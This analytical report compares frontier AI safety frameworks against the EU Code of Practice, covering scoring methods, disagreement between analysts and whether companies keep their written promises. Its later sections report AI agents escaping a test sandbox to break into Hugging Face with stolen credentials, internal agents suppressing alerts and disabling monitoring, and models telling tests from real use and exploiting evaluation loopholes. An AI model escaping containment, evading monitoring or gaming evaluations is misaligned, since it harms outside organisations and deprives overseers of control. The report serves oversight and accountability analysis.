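The "peer ceiling" is SaferAI's name for the score a company would get by adopting the best existing clause on every criterion. The ceilings for the four dimensions are 47% for risk identification, 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, 54% for risk treatment and 75% for risk governance. Their average is 53.75%, which supports the 54% in the study's abstract over the 51% in its body.

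The ceiling describes an imaginary policy that combines several companies' best clauses, including Anthropic's schedule for repeating evaluations, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, G42's management risk committee and Amazon's detailed security measures. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best clause came from outside the five companies that SaferAI regards as the leading developers. This is some evidence that stronger promises are feasible, since another company has already made them. But SaferAI also suggests that companies with less advanced models may face less pressure to carry out their promises, which makes ambitious ones easier to publish.

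The peer ceiling measures the best that companies have written, judged by SaferAI's criteria, not what the Code requires. If no company has a good clause on a subject, the ceiling for that subject is low, even if the Code requires one. The ceiling for setting a risk tolerance (the most risk a company will accept) is only 23%, but Measure 4.1 still requires signatories to set acceptance criteria for systemic risks, regardless of what their peers have done.

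Some of the Code's requirements do not affect the ceiling. Measure 1.4 requires a company to give a regulator its complete, unredacted framework, but none of SaferAI's criteria does, so a policy could match the best clause on every criterion and still omit this requirement. The ceiling can also rise when one company publishes a stronger clause, even though the Code has not changed.

An equivalent figure for the Code would be the number of its sub-requirements that at least one company's published policy fully meets. For these, other companies would already have a public example to copy. The remaining sub-requirements would need closer attention, because companies might find them difficult, consider their practices confidential or not have written about them.

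### One score or a verdict on every part

A single score is easier to read than a full table. Even if an analyst split each of the Code's 32 measures into only four parts, a table for twelve companies would have 1,536 cells, and few journalists or investors would read them all. SaferAI argues that numbers also let observers track companies over time, and that public ratings may encourage improvement because companies care about their reputations. A score with published weights is also more transparent than leaving readers to form an overall impression, because readers can see and challenge the weights.

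But the same number can stand for very different problems. SaferAI's criterion on pausing covers whether a company will stop developing or deploying a model if its safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI all scored 50%, the highest score on this criterion:

- OpenAI would "halt further development" at its Critical level, but its policy does not address withdrawing a model already in use.
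- Anthropic commits to pausing the training of more capable models, but uses weaker wording for decisions about deployment.
- Meta makes a clear promise to stop, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario.
- xAI covers shutting down a system, but only as something it "may" do.

A regulator would have a different question for each company, and each company would need to change a different part of its policy, but the 50% score doesn't show these differences. The score is also the same for xAI's optional shutdown and OpenAI's firm promise to halt, which is hard to defend in a comparison with Measure 4.2, which lets a signatory proceed only if the risks are acceptable.

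Reporting each sub-requirement separately is therefore better for a comparison with the Code. Each partial match should be labelled with what is missing, using categories such as scope, verb or recipient, so that readers can look for patterns across companies. A short summary can use counts. For the hypothetical policy above, "one met, two partly met, two missing" takes little more space than "40%" and is much less likely to be mistaken for a degree of compliance.

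An analyst who still needs a ranking can calculate one from these verdicts and test it with different weights. In SaferAI's results, Anthropic scores higher than Cohere in all four dimensions, so no choice of weights could reverse their order. Anthropic's narrow lead over OpenAI depends on the weight given to governance, so an analyst would do better to report the two as close than to name a winner.

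## Where have analysts reached different verdicts, and why?

In late 2025, METR, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute judged the same versions of the leading companies' policies, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's. Most of their verdicts that seem to conflict answer different questions. A few do contradict each other, because they give answers to the same question about the same text that cannot both be true. An analyst who wants to reuse one of those verdicts in a crosswalk has to check the policy itself.

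### Accountability and audit

METR counts accountability as present if a company intends to set up internal and external oversight of how it carries out its policy, and all twelve policies pass. But in SaferAI's study, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the median score for risk governance is 20%. Seven of the twelve companies score zero for involving an internal audit function in AI governance: OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere.

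Both results can be true, because a company can plan some oversight without having internal auditors. At Cohere, which has the lowest governance score, the chief executive delegates authority over risk to the chief scientist, and the company mentions penetration testing by independent third parties. Clauses like these can satisfy a test of whether oversight is present. SaferAI's 20 governance criteria include a board committee, a management risk committee and protection for staff who report problems, and Cohere scores zero on half of the 20.

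The Future of Life Institute found no audit clauses in Meta's or xAI's framework, and SaferAI nearly agrees. SaferAI gives Meta 0% for internal audit and 10% for external audit, and gives xAI 10% for each. xAI received its internal audit score for promising to "regularly review" its own adherence to the framework. A company's review of itself is not the independent assurance described in Measure 8.1, so both analysts' findings would lead to the same verdict in a crosswalk.

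SaferAI and the institute divide audits differently, which affects how their assessments of OpenAI compare. The institute has one row for audit, and its entry for OpenAI describes regular third-party audits of security controls. SaferAI has separate criteria for internal and external audit. It gives OpenAI 50% for external audit, partly for the same security audits, and 0% for internal audit. Quoting only the 0% would make the two analysts appear to disagree.

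The institute and SaferAI do disagree about whether Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is part of its board. The institute describes Anthropic's oversight as coming from its board, "including the Long-Term Benefit Trust". SaferAI treats the Trust as a separate body, giving Anthropic 25% for board-level oversight and 75% for oversight by the outside body. SaferAI's quotations support its reading, since they show Anthropic consulting the Trust on policy changes and sending it reports. The difference matters for the Code because Measure 8.1 lets a company assign oversight either to a committee of its board or to a suitable independent body.

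### Thresholds and acceptable risk

METR found that nine policies had capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. But SaferAI scored every company below 25% on setting a risk tolerance, which is the most risk a company will accept. SaferAI's example is a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage.

SaferAI's scoring also makes a high mark on tolerance very difficult without numbers. Defining the tolerance makes up 80% of the mark, divided equally among three criteria. One asks for a tolerance in words, and the other two require probabilities. The remaining 20% is for the process of setting the tolerance, such as consulting the public or regulators. A company that described its tolerance perfectly in words, but gave no probabilities and documented no process, would score

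$$0.8 \times \frac{100 + 0 + 0}{3} \approx 27$$

or 27%. Meta had the highest mark, 22%, after earning 75% on the criterion about words. The yardstick therefore explains much of the gap between METR's nine policies and SaferAI's low scores. Measure 4.1 requires measurable tiers, but it does not require a company to express acceptable risk as a probability.

The SaferAI criterion closest to METR's element is whether a company defines thresholds in words for all its risks. The nine companies that METR counts as having thresholds score 25% or 50% on it, while Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA score 10%, so the two analysts divide the companies in the same way.

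In its row on risk tolerance, the Future of Life Institute describes Anthropic's capability thresholds as the upper bound of the risk that the company considers acceptable. SaferAI treats risk tolerance separately from capability thresholds and gives Anthropic 7% for setting a tolerance. Measure 4.1 of the Code covers both, so a crosswalk should keep them in separate rows.

METR's separate list of threats includes cyber operations for version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but the institute lists Anthropic's thresholds only for CBRN weapons and automated AI research. Both can be right, since a policy can discuss a threat without setting a threshold for it. An analyst who used METR's list to identify tiers would credit Anthropic with a cyberattack tier that the institute did not find.

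Two disagreements about thresholds are harder to reconcile. Both concern "key control indicators", SaferAI's term for measurable signs of how well a safeguard works. SaferAI writes that no company specifies a measurable threshold for its safeguards against misuse, and gives a refusal rate above 99% as an example of such a threshold. It scores xAI 0% on this criterion. But the institute and METR both report that xAI set a limit of answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries, which implies a refusal rate above 95% if the model declines the rest.

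SaferAI might classify the limit as a measure of risk instead of safeguards, but it also gives xAI only 10% for quantitative risk thresholds. SaferAI's glossary lists the percentage of harmful requests refused as an example of a control indicator, so the institute's description is more accurate. Raising xAI's score on the criterion from 0% to 50% would add less than half a percentage point to its total score of 16%.

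The other disagreement concerns Meta. The institute, using SaferAI's vocabulary, writes that Meta has no control indicators to go with its risk thresholds. SaferAI gives Meta 75% for describing the security required at each risk level, and quotes a rule for the Critical level that limits access "to a small number of experts". The institute's flat statement is difficult to defend, although a score below 75% might be justified because the rule is arguably a security measure and not an indicator of how well security works. The two are much closer on safeguards against misuse, where SaferAI gives Meta only 10% because Meta promises to reduce risk to "moderate levels" without defining them well.

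### Whether a company would hold back a model

xAI's policy produced the widest spread of verdicts. METR counts conditions for halting deployment as present and conditions for halting development as absent. The Future of Life Institute writes that xAI does not explicitly define how it reaches deployment decisions. SaferAI gives xAI 50% for its policy on putting development on hold, which no company exceeds, but only 10% for its protocol for deciding whether to proceed.

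Each analyst relied on a different part of the policy:

- METR quotes xAI's "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment", which are the limits on restricted answers and on dishonesty.
- The institute quotes a passage in which xAI argues that the benefits of deployment may outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies.
- SaferAI, in explaining the 50%, quotes the clause under which xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

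METR and the institute disagree about whether xAI has committed to stop deploying a model when mitigations are not ready, which is how METR defines the element. The institute has the better argument, because xAI has not made that commitment if it may release a model that exceeds a limit when the expected benefits are large enough. The two verdicts would be compatible if METR had asked only whether xAI sets a condition for deployment. xAI does set one, but does not make clear what happens if a model fails it. However, the institute's own cell begins by describing deployment as "gated by benchmark-linked thresholds", which is closer to METR's reading.

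METR and SaferAI also disagree about whether xAI's policy sets conditions for halting development. METR found none, while SaferAI gave xAI a joint top score on a criterion about such conditions. METR's verdict fits the quoted clause better, because shutting down a system most naturally refers to a model already in use. A crosswalk should therefore list the clause under responses to risks after release and not count it as a promise to stop training.

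Google DeepMind's policy raises a similar problem. METR counts both kinds of halting condition as present, while SaferAI gives the company 10%. METR quotes a passage that gives conditions under which Google DeepMind will consider a risk acceptable and continue, and apparently infers that the company would otherwise stop. SaferAI looked for a policy of stopping until controls are sufficient.

The Code also frames its rule as a condition for continuing, so METR's approach is reasonable. But Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to proceed *only* if the risks are acceptable, while Google DeepMind introduces its conditions with "if, for example", which allows for other conditions. One of the listed conditions is also weaker than it first appears, because the company may accept its security as adequate if it matches the security that others apply to similar models. An analyst should record a partial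 match and quote the words "for example" when explaining why.

### Why analysts can see the same revision as progress or retreat

Analysts can reach different verdicts because they read different versions of a framework, as with the council names that the Future of Life Institute took from version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework. They can also disagree about the same version when only one of them compares it with the previous version.

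Analysts reached different verdicts on version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework. In the winter edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute reports praise for the framework's new coverage of harmful manipulation and misalignment. SaferAI compared the text with version 2.0 and found that several thresholds had become less precise. Version 2.0 described a large acceleration of AI research as, for example, twice the rate of 2020 to 2024, while version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". The company also merged two cyberattack thresholds that had numerical benchmarks into one shared definition. SaferAI lowered its scores for thresholds and risk tolerance as a result.

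These findings are compatible, because Google DeepMind covered more risks but defined some of the old ones less exactly. A crosswalk would show an improvement in the row for a manipulation tier and a decline in the row for measurable tiers. A single grade combines the two changes, so it depends on which the grader considers more important.

xAI also revised its policy during 2025. The institute lists the formal publication of xAI's framework as progress and notes its numerical thresholds. SaferAI emphasises what xAI removed between its February draft and the August version. The draft had set specific capability thresholds, and SaferAI reports that Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The August version no longer contained them. xAI had also committed in February to having outside teams test its safeguards, and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in some cases.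 In August it wrote only that it "may" notify them, and the commitment to outside testing was gone.

Discretionary wording such as "may" counts against a company in SaferAI's scoring but not in METR's presence test. To check whether this explains a disagreement, an analyst can replace "may" with "will" in the clause and see whether the two verdicts would then match. If they would, the analysts disagree about how to treat discretion.

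### What individual judgement explains

Someone comparing two verdicts can rule out the other causes in a similar way. If the analysts' definitions differ, the disagreement may come from the standard they applied. If one verdict covers a whole domain and the other a single clause, they can look for a narrower score, as with thresholds and audits. They can check version numbers to see whether the analysts used different documents or dates. Any remaining disagreement probably comes from individual judgement or a mistake.

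The role of judgement is easiest to see within a single study, where the criteria and scoring rules stay the same. On halting development, SaferAI gives xAI 50% and Microsoft 25%. Microsoft makes a firm commitment, quoted by METR, that if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, "we will pause development and deployment" until mitigation improves. xAI's clause is optional and refers to shutting down a system. SaferAI's rule that discretionary language should score lower would suggest a higher score for Microsoft than for xAI. G42 also gets 25%, despite a firm commitment to pause further development if it cannot reach the required level of security. Microsoft and G42 leave some details open, which might justify a modest score, but it is hard to see why xAI should get twice as much.

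SaferAI's score for xAI's security measures is another borderline case. METR counts xAI's policy as including security for model weights, quoting xAI's claim that its standards are sufficient to stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical model information. SaferAI quotes part of the same sentence but gives xAI 0% because xAI provides no detail about the measures. Since xAI does mention the subject, 10% would fit SaferAI's scale better.

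SaferAI does give xAI 25% on a separate criterion for the level of security a company aims for. That criterion is closer to the Code's Measure 6.1, which covers defining the attackers that security should stop. The criterion with the zero is closer to Measure 6.2, which covers the security measures themselves. An analyst who copied only the zero into a crosswalk could miss a partial match with Measure 6.1.

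### Similar rankings and shared material

The rankings agree more than one might expect from the individual verdicts. The table compares the five companies that had published a framework and appear in both SaferAI's study and the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 index. The institute's scores are grade-point averages.

| Company | SaferAI, total | Future of Life Institute, safety frameworks | Future of Life Institute, whole index |
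|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.65 | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.55 | 2.31 |
| Meta | 21% | 1.62 | 1.10 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 2.45 | 2.08 |
| xAI | 16% | 1.50 | 1.17 |

SaferAI and the institute's safety-frameworks domain rank nine of the ten possible pairs among the five companies in the same order. They differ only on whether Meta or Google DeepMind ranks higher. In the whole index, xAI also moves slightly ahead of Meta.

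The two assessments differ more in the gaps between scores than in the order. SaferAI sees two leading frameworks and places Google DeepMind close to Meta, 14 percentage points behind Anthropic. The institute's reviewers see three, placing Google DeepMind 0.2 grade points behind Anthropic and more than 0.8 ahead of Meta.

The institute's use of evidence from outside the frameworks is a convincing explanation for the whole index, but less so for the safety-frameworks domain, which is supposed to assess the frameworks themselves. The choice of weights may matter as much in that domain. Meta scores higher than Google DeepMind in three of SaferAI's four dimensions, and Google DeepMind leads by seven points in the fourth, risk treatment. If SaferAI gave risk treatment a third of the total instead of a quarter, and divided the rest equally among the other three, Google DeepMind would move narrowly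 ahead. The institute's reviewers were free to choose such weights.

As noted earlier, the Future of Life Institute drew on SaferAI's work, and the layout of its evidence follows SaferAI's. The institute's governance sheet has six rows, numbered 4.1 to 4.6, on decision making, advice and challenge, audit, oversight, culture and transparency. SaferAI's governance criteria have the same six groups, in the same order and with the same numbers. The institute credits SaferAI with conducting the analysis in its description of the domain, but says elsewhere in the same index that its own reviewers did all the scoring.

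The institute and SaferAI disagreed over Meta's control indicators and xAI's numerical limit, which suggests that the institute's reviewers did not simply copy SaferAI's conclusions. However, their view of what a framework should contain is not independent of SaferAI's.

METR's agreement with SaferAI on thresholds is better evidence, because the two started from different sources and still identified the same nine companies.

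### Measuring agreement between graders

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cells in which two analysts give the same verdict. It can be misleading, because two people who assigned verdicts at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cells on which the analysts agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each analyst uses each verdict.

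As a hypothetical example, suppose two analysts each judge 100 sub-requirements, and each marks 50 as met and 50 as not met. At random, both would say "met" for about 25 and "not met" for another 25, so chance alone would produce 50% agreement. If they actually agree on 70%, then

$$\kappa = \frac{0.7 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.4$$

The analysts' kappa is 0.4, which means their agreement is 40% of the way from what chance would produce (0) to perfect agreement (1).

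The published verdicts of METR and SaferAI allow a rough calculation for all twelve companies. In the table, a SaferAI score of 25% or more counts as "present", because SaferAI gives 10% to subjects that a policy barely acknowledges.

| METR's element | Closest SaferAI criterion | Same verdict | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Risk thresholds defined in words | 12 of 12 | 1.00 |
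| Drawing out full capabilities | Testing matches attackers' likely efforts | 12 of 12 | 1.00 |
| Halting development | Policy to put development on hold | 9 of 12 | 0.40 |
| Frequency of evaluations | Frequency of evaluations | 8 of 12 | 0.38 |
| Security for model weights | Precisely defined security measures | 9 of 12 | 0.31 |

The analysts agree on nine companies for both security and halting development, but kappa is lower for security. METR finds security in eleven of the twelve policies, so much of the agreement there could arise by chance.

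The result for evaluation frequency comes mainly from different definitions. METR counts OpenAI's list of the kinds of deployment that require an evaluation. SaferAI wants a regular schedule, such as Naver's promise to evaluate every three months or after a sixfold increase in performance, and gives OpenAI, Meta and Amazon 0%. Kappa therefore reflects differences in both definitions and judgements, and can't separate the two unless both analysts use the same definitions.

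The figures also depend heavily on the cut-off. If a SaferAI score of 10% counted as present, kappa for security would double to about 0.6, but kappa for capability thresholds would fall from 1 to 0, because every company would reach the cut-off. With only twelve companies, a single changed verdict can change kappa a lot. Kappa is useless for accountability because METR gives all twelve companies the same verdict, so agreement cannot exceed what chance would produce, whatever the other analyst decides.

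Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious. For ordered grades such as "missing", "partial" and "full", analysts can use a weighted version:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,e_{ij}}$$

In this formula, $o_{ij}$ is the share of cells that one analyst grades $i$ and the other grades $j$, and $e_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. The weight $w_{ij}$ is the number of steps between the two grades (0, 1 or 2).

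Suppose two analysts grade 100 cells, each giving 30 "full", 40 "partial" and 30 "missing", and they agree on 70. Ordinary kappa is 0.55. If all 30 disagreements are one step apart, weighted kappa is 0.64. If in all 30 one analyst gives "full" and the other "missing", weighted kappa is 0.29. The second result should worry the analysts much more, because one-step differences may only mean that the line between two grades is unclear.

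On SaferAI's scale, the weights could be the differences between scores in percentage points, so that a disagreement between 25% and 75% would count five times as much as one between 0% and 10%. Anyone who reports a weighted kappa needs to state the weights, because the result depends on them.

None of the three studies publishes kappa or a similar measure of agreement between scorers. SaferAI's two initial scorers covered different dimensions, and the team revised the scores until "disagreements were minimal". This process probably made the scores more consistent, but it did not produce two complete sets of independent scores to compare. The final table does not show which criteria the researchers disagreed on.

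At least three reviewers graded each domain for the Future of Life Institute, which publishes only the average grades and keeps individual ones confidential. Readers therefore cannot tell whether nearly all the reviewers behind Google DeepMind's 2.45 chose a C+ or whether they were deeply split. With three reviewers, if one changed a grade by a single step, such as from C+ to B−, the average would change by about 0.1, which is the entire gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in that domain.

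SaferAI publishes its quotations and reasons, so outside readers could help fill this gap. Two readers could score a sample of the quoted clauses without seeing SaferAI's scores, then use weighted kappa to measure their agreement with each other and with SaferAI. For a crosswalk with the Code, readers could run the same test and publish their initial disagreements along with the agreed verdicts.

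## Does a match in the text say anything about practice?

A match between a clause and the Code shows only that the company wrote the commitment down. There is little public evidence on whether companies act on these commitments. That evidence suggests that they keep some promises and neglect others, and that a well-written policy does not rule out a serious failure.

### Four different claims

Suppose a company's policy contains a promise to test every new model's hacking ability in an isolated environment before release. Someone could cite this clause in support of four different claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

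| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The policy contains the promise | The clause |
| The company keeps the promise | A test report for a particular model |
| The company keeps it reliably | Independent checks of the records for every model, including those it released in a hurry |
| Keeping the promise reduces risk | Data showing that the tests identify dangerous models and that the isolation holds |

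A crosswalk is evidence only that the policy contains the promise. As SaferAI acknowledges about its own study, judging the quality of a company's processes would require internal documents and data on whether safeguards work as intended.

A company can test every model as promised and still miss a danger. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Safeguards can also fail even when a company applies them as promised. The same report describes a public exercise that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

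An outside audit helps only with the questions it covers. SaferAI notes that the third-party review Anthropic promised in version 2.2 of its policy is limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A good result would show that Anthropic had followed its procedures, but not that those procedures made its models safer.

### Errors in both directions

A crosswalk can make a company look more careful than it is. SaferAI gives the example of xAI, whose framework included a commitment to share evaluation results. An analyst who read only the text would have recorded a match, but xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card (a document that describes a model's test results and limits). xAI had published only a draft of the framework by then, so it could argue that the commitment was not yet in force.

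Meta's whistleblowing policy could match the Code's example of protecting staff from retaliation, in Measure 8.3, while employees still had good reason to keep quiet. The Future of Life Institute considers the policy itself reasonable, but says Meta undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

Companies may also do things that their policies omit. Anthropic published research on open-ended testing in 2022, but SaferAI gave no credit for work outside the frameworks. A crosswalk would also leave the cell for open-ended testing empty, even if Anthropic ran these tests on every model.

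Companies may write too little because details about security can help attackers and a precise promise can create legal liability. But a company that cares about public ratings may make strong promises mainly to improve its reputation. SaferAI warns that a company with good practices and sparse documents could score lower than one with poor practices and clear documents. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without independent audits, so they cannot correct a ranking by marking every company down by the same amount.

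### What is known about whether companies keep their promises

Few outsiders have checked whether companies follow their frameworks. Bengio and colleagues give three reasons: most frameworks are recent, companies publish little about how they apply them, and there are no standardised external audits. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for having an independent party assess whether a company follows its own framework, partly because customers, governments and other developers often cannot tell. G42 has promised annual external audits of its compliance, which is among the strongest clauses on this subject, but someone still has to check that the audits take place.

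The most detailed figures on adherence concern an older set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that fifteen AI companies made to the White House in 2023. Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments covered subjects such as testing models before release, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on capabilities and safety. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the commitments' own wording. They counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

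On average, companies satisfied 53% of the 30 indicators, ranging from four (13%) for Apple to 25 (83%) for OpenAI. Every company reported on its models' capabilities, which also helps market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights, and none of the other five scored above 66.7%, so the average cannot exceed 20.8%. The study's average for this commitment is 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results, so the lower figure must be closer.

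Two of the researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed on 75.6% of them before discussing the rest. If both answered "yes" about as often as in the final scores, chance alone would produce about 50% agreement, and Cohen's kappa would be roughly 0.5. The scorers disagreed fairly often even on yes-or-no questions, and Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the commitments' ambiguous wording.

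A zero in this study means that the researchers found too little public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Most of the commitments did not include an agreement to publish anything. A "yes" can also be weak evidence that a company kept its promise. Watermarking had the highest average, 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or image models passed automatically. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the commitment. Meta passed on protecting children because of a partnership with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

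Eight companies appear in both this study and SaferAI's, which allows a rough comparison of what they write with what they can show they have done. The policy score below is SaferAI's total for the framework, and the White House score is the share of the 30 indicators the company satisfied.

| Company | Policy score, 2025 | White House score, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% |
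| Meta | 21% | 67% |
| Google (DeepMind) | 20% | 77% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73% |
| Amazon | 18% | 67% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 50% |
| Cohere | 8% | 43% |

The two rankings are similar, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean an identical order). This is some evidence that companies with better policies also do more. However, both scores favour companies that publish a lot, so the correlation may partly reflect how much each company publishes. The two studies also cover different promises and dates.

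The Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey asked companies directly about practices on which they publish little, such as whistleblower protection and external testing. The answers can reveal practices that a policy omits, but they are still a company's own account. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Three of the four received failing grades overall in the institute's index, and readers cannot tell how far those grades reflect poor practice rather than missing evidence. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their model weights, since the businesses using its models choose their own safety controls.

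The institute concluded that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Its evidence is that the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI make reassuring statements that don't fit their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. That is a good reason to distrust general assurances, but a weaker reason to distrust specific clauses, such as a promise to run a particular test.

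There is also evidence that companies sometimes act on specific clauses. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers applied stronger safeguards as a precaution, either because a model had triggered an early warning or because they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold. At least by their own account, these developers changed what they did because of an if-then promise.

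### A safeguard with a disputed trigger

A case from February 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company has kept a promise, even when the text is public. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and wrote in the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that it was treating the model as High in cybersecurity and "activating the associated safeguards", although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. It had not done this for any earlier launch.

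Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework requires special protections for models with high cyber risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had left out these protections, because it found no sign that they were in place before the model's release. OpenAI replied that they are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone on long tasks. It also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report.

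A crosswalk would have recorded that the policy contained these safeguards. It would have been more useful with separate rows for the safeguard and the condition that triggers it, since the dispute was entirely about the condition. An analyst reading only the framework would also have missed OpenAI's interpretation, which appeared in a document about one model.

### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had reached outside organisations' computer systems. OpenAI's incident led to a lawsuit. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI announced on 21 July that an AI agent had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company. The agent used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability.

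OpenAI did try to isolate the models, a practice known as sandboxing, but the isolation failed. Bengio and colleagues had described sandboxing as an effective way to limit the harm an AI agent can do.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (CBS News) adds the allegations that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs of agents escaping and that the attack was one of 80 known incidents. If that figure is correct, it is strong evidence about reliability, because a single escape could be bad luck.

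No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. It also says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports on the incident.

After the incident, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. Critics had raised the same part of OpenAI's framework in February. It is also an open question whether a test counts as internal deployment, which affects whether the safeguards apply.

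Several of the Code's measures are also relevant:

- Measure 2.1 (identifying risks): OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers both loss of control and cyberattacks, so a crosswalk made in June would have shown a match.
- Measure 5.1 (robust safety mitigations): the adversarial pressure came from the model itself, not from users trying to trick it.
- Measure 6.1 (defining attackers): a policy that covers thieves and insiders could look like a good match without considering the model as an attacker. A strict analyst could count the model among the "other expected threat actors" that the measure mentions.
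- Measure 9.3 (reporting incidents): the deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days, but OpenAI's public announcement does not reveal when it told the AI Office.

One of the two models was unreleased, so an analyst would also have to decide which duties apply before a model reaches the market. Some probably do, because Measure 1.2 refers to tests that companies run throughout a model's life.

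A crosswalk might have drawn attention to the right area, but it could not have revealed the flaw in OpenAI's test environment. SaferAI found that measures against loss of control were the weakest part of the policies' risk treatment, with a median score of 6%. OpenAI scored highest, at 30%, but mostly described how a safe model should behave, without measurable thresholds. A presence test based on METR's nine elements would have been less useful, because none of them concerns isolating models during testing. An analyst could now add a row for how a company contains a model while testing its full abilities.

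The Future of Life Institute's written advice to OpenAI came closer to the problem than its grade did. Using evidence from before the incident, the institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal deployment before using a model widely inside the company.

OpenAI and Anthropic also had the two highest-scoring frameworks in both SaferAI's study and the institute's index, so a high score for a policy is a poor basis for assuming that a company has its models under control. This doesn't show that better policies lead to more incidents, because these companies build some of the most capable models, and other developers may have had similar incidents without noticing or disclosing them.

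Monitoring can fail in the same way as isolation. The Associated Press reports that Bonta's complaint cites an early October disclosure by OpenAI that agents the company used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A policy that promised such monitoring would still match the text of the Code.

### How long a match lasts

A company can also remove a promise before anyone has tested whether the company would keep it. In February 2026, Anthropic published version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped its commitment to pause even if its competitors did not.

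By July, the Future of Life Institute had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned such pledges. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and said it had undermined safety frameworks in general. Axios notes that several of the reviewers are prominent advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI, which may affect how harshly they judge a revision. But SaferAI, whose tone is more neutral, also reports that Anthropic removed its pledge.

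The companies' main reason is competition. Anthropic had already used this argument in version 2.2 to justify the competitor exception, saying that if a rival lacked equivalent safeguards, the extra risk from Anthropic's own model "would be small". Google DeepMind's version 3.0 lets the company consider how little risk its model adds to that of competitors' models, and refers to balancing safety with innovation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has argued that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors proceed with weaker safeguards.

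Another reason is flexibility. SaferAI mentions the argument that overly rigid commitments can distort a company's assessment of risk, and cites Anthropic's revision as an example of companies keeping their policies flexible. The argument is plausible in a young field, where a threshold written two years ago may now measure the wrong thing. SaferAI also credits Anthropic with explaining its change at length, while xAI and Google DeepMind weakened clauses in 2025 without a clear justification.

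The competitive argument is reasonable for a single company, since a pause might achieve little if a careless rival carried on, but every company can use it. SaferAI warns that when one company lowers its standards, it also lowers the baseline the others measure themselves against. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic partly addressed this by promising that if it lowered its safeguards for competitive reasons, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

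A weaker text doesn't always mean weaker practice, because a company may simplify its public policy while improving its internal processes. A signatory that deletes a promise still has the duty, because Measure 4.2 still applies. A weaker pledge matters more in Meta's case because Meta has not signed the Code, which leaves only the AI Act and the voluntary promises it made in Seoul.

A crosswalk is more informative if the analyst keeps deleted clauses in the table, with the dates they applied. Someone deciding how much to rely on a match could then see whether the clause had stayed in the text through several revisions or had been added only last month.

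### Why written commitments still matter

Published clauses let critics accuse a company of a specific failure. The Midas Project could name a missing safeguard because OpenAI had published a policy that seemed to require it. Without that policy, the group could only have argued that OpenAI should be more careful. SaferAI's criticism of xAI over Grok 4 also depended on a written promise.

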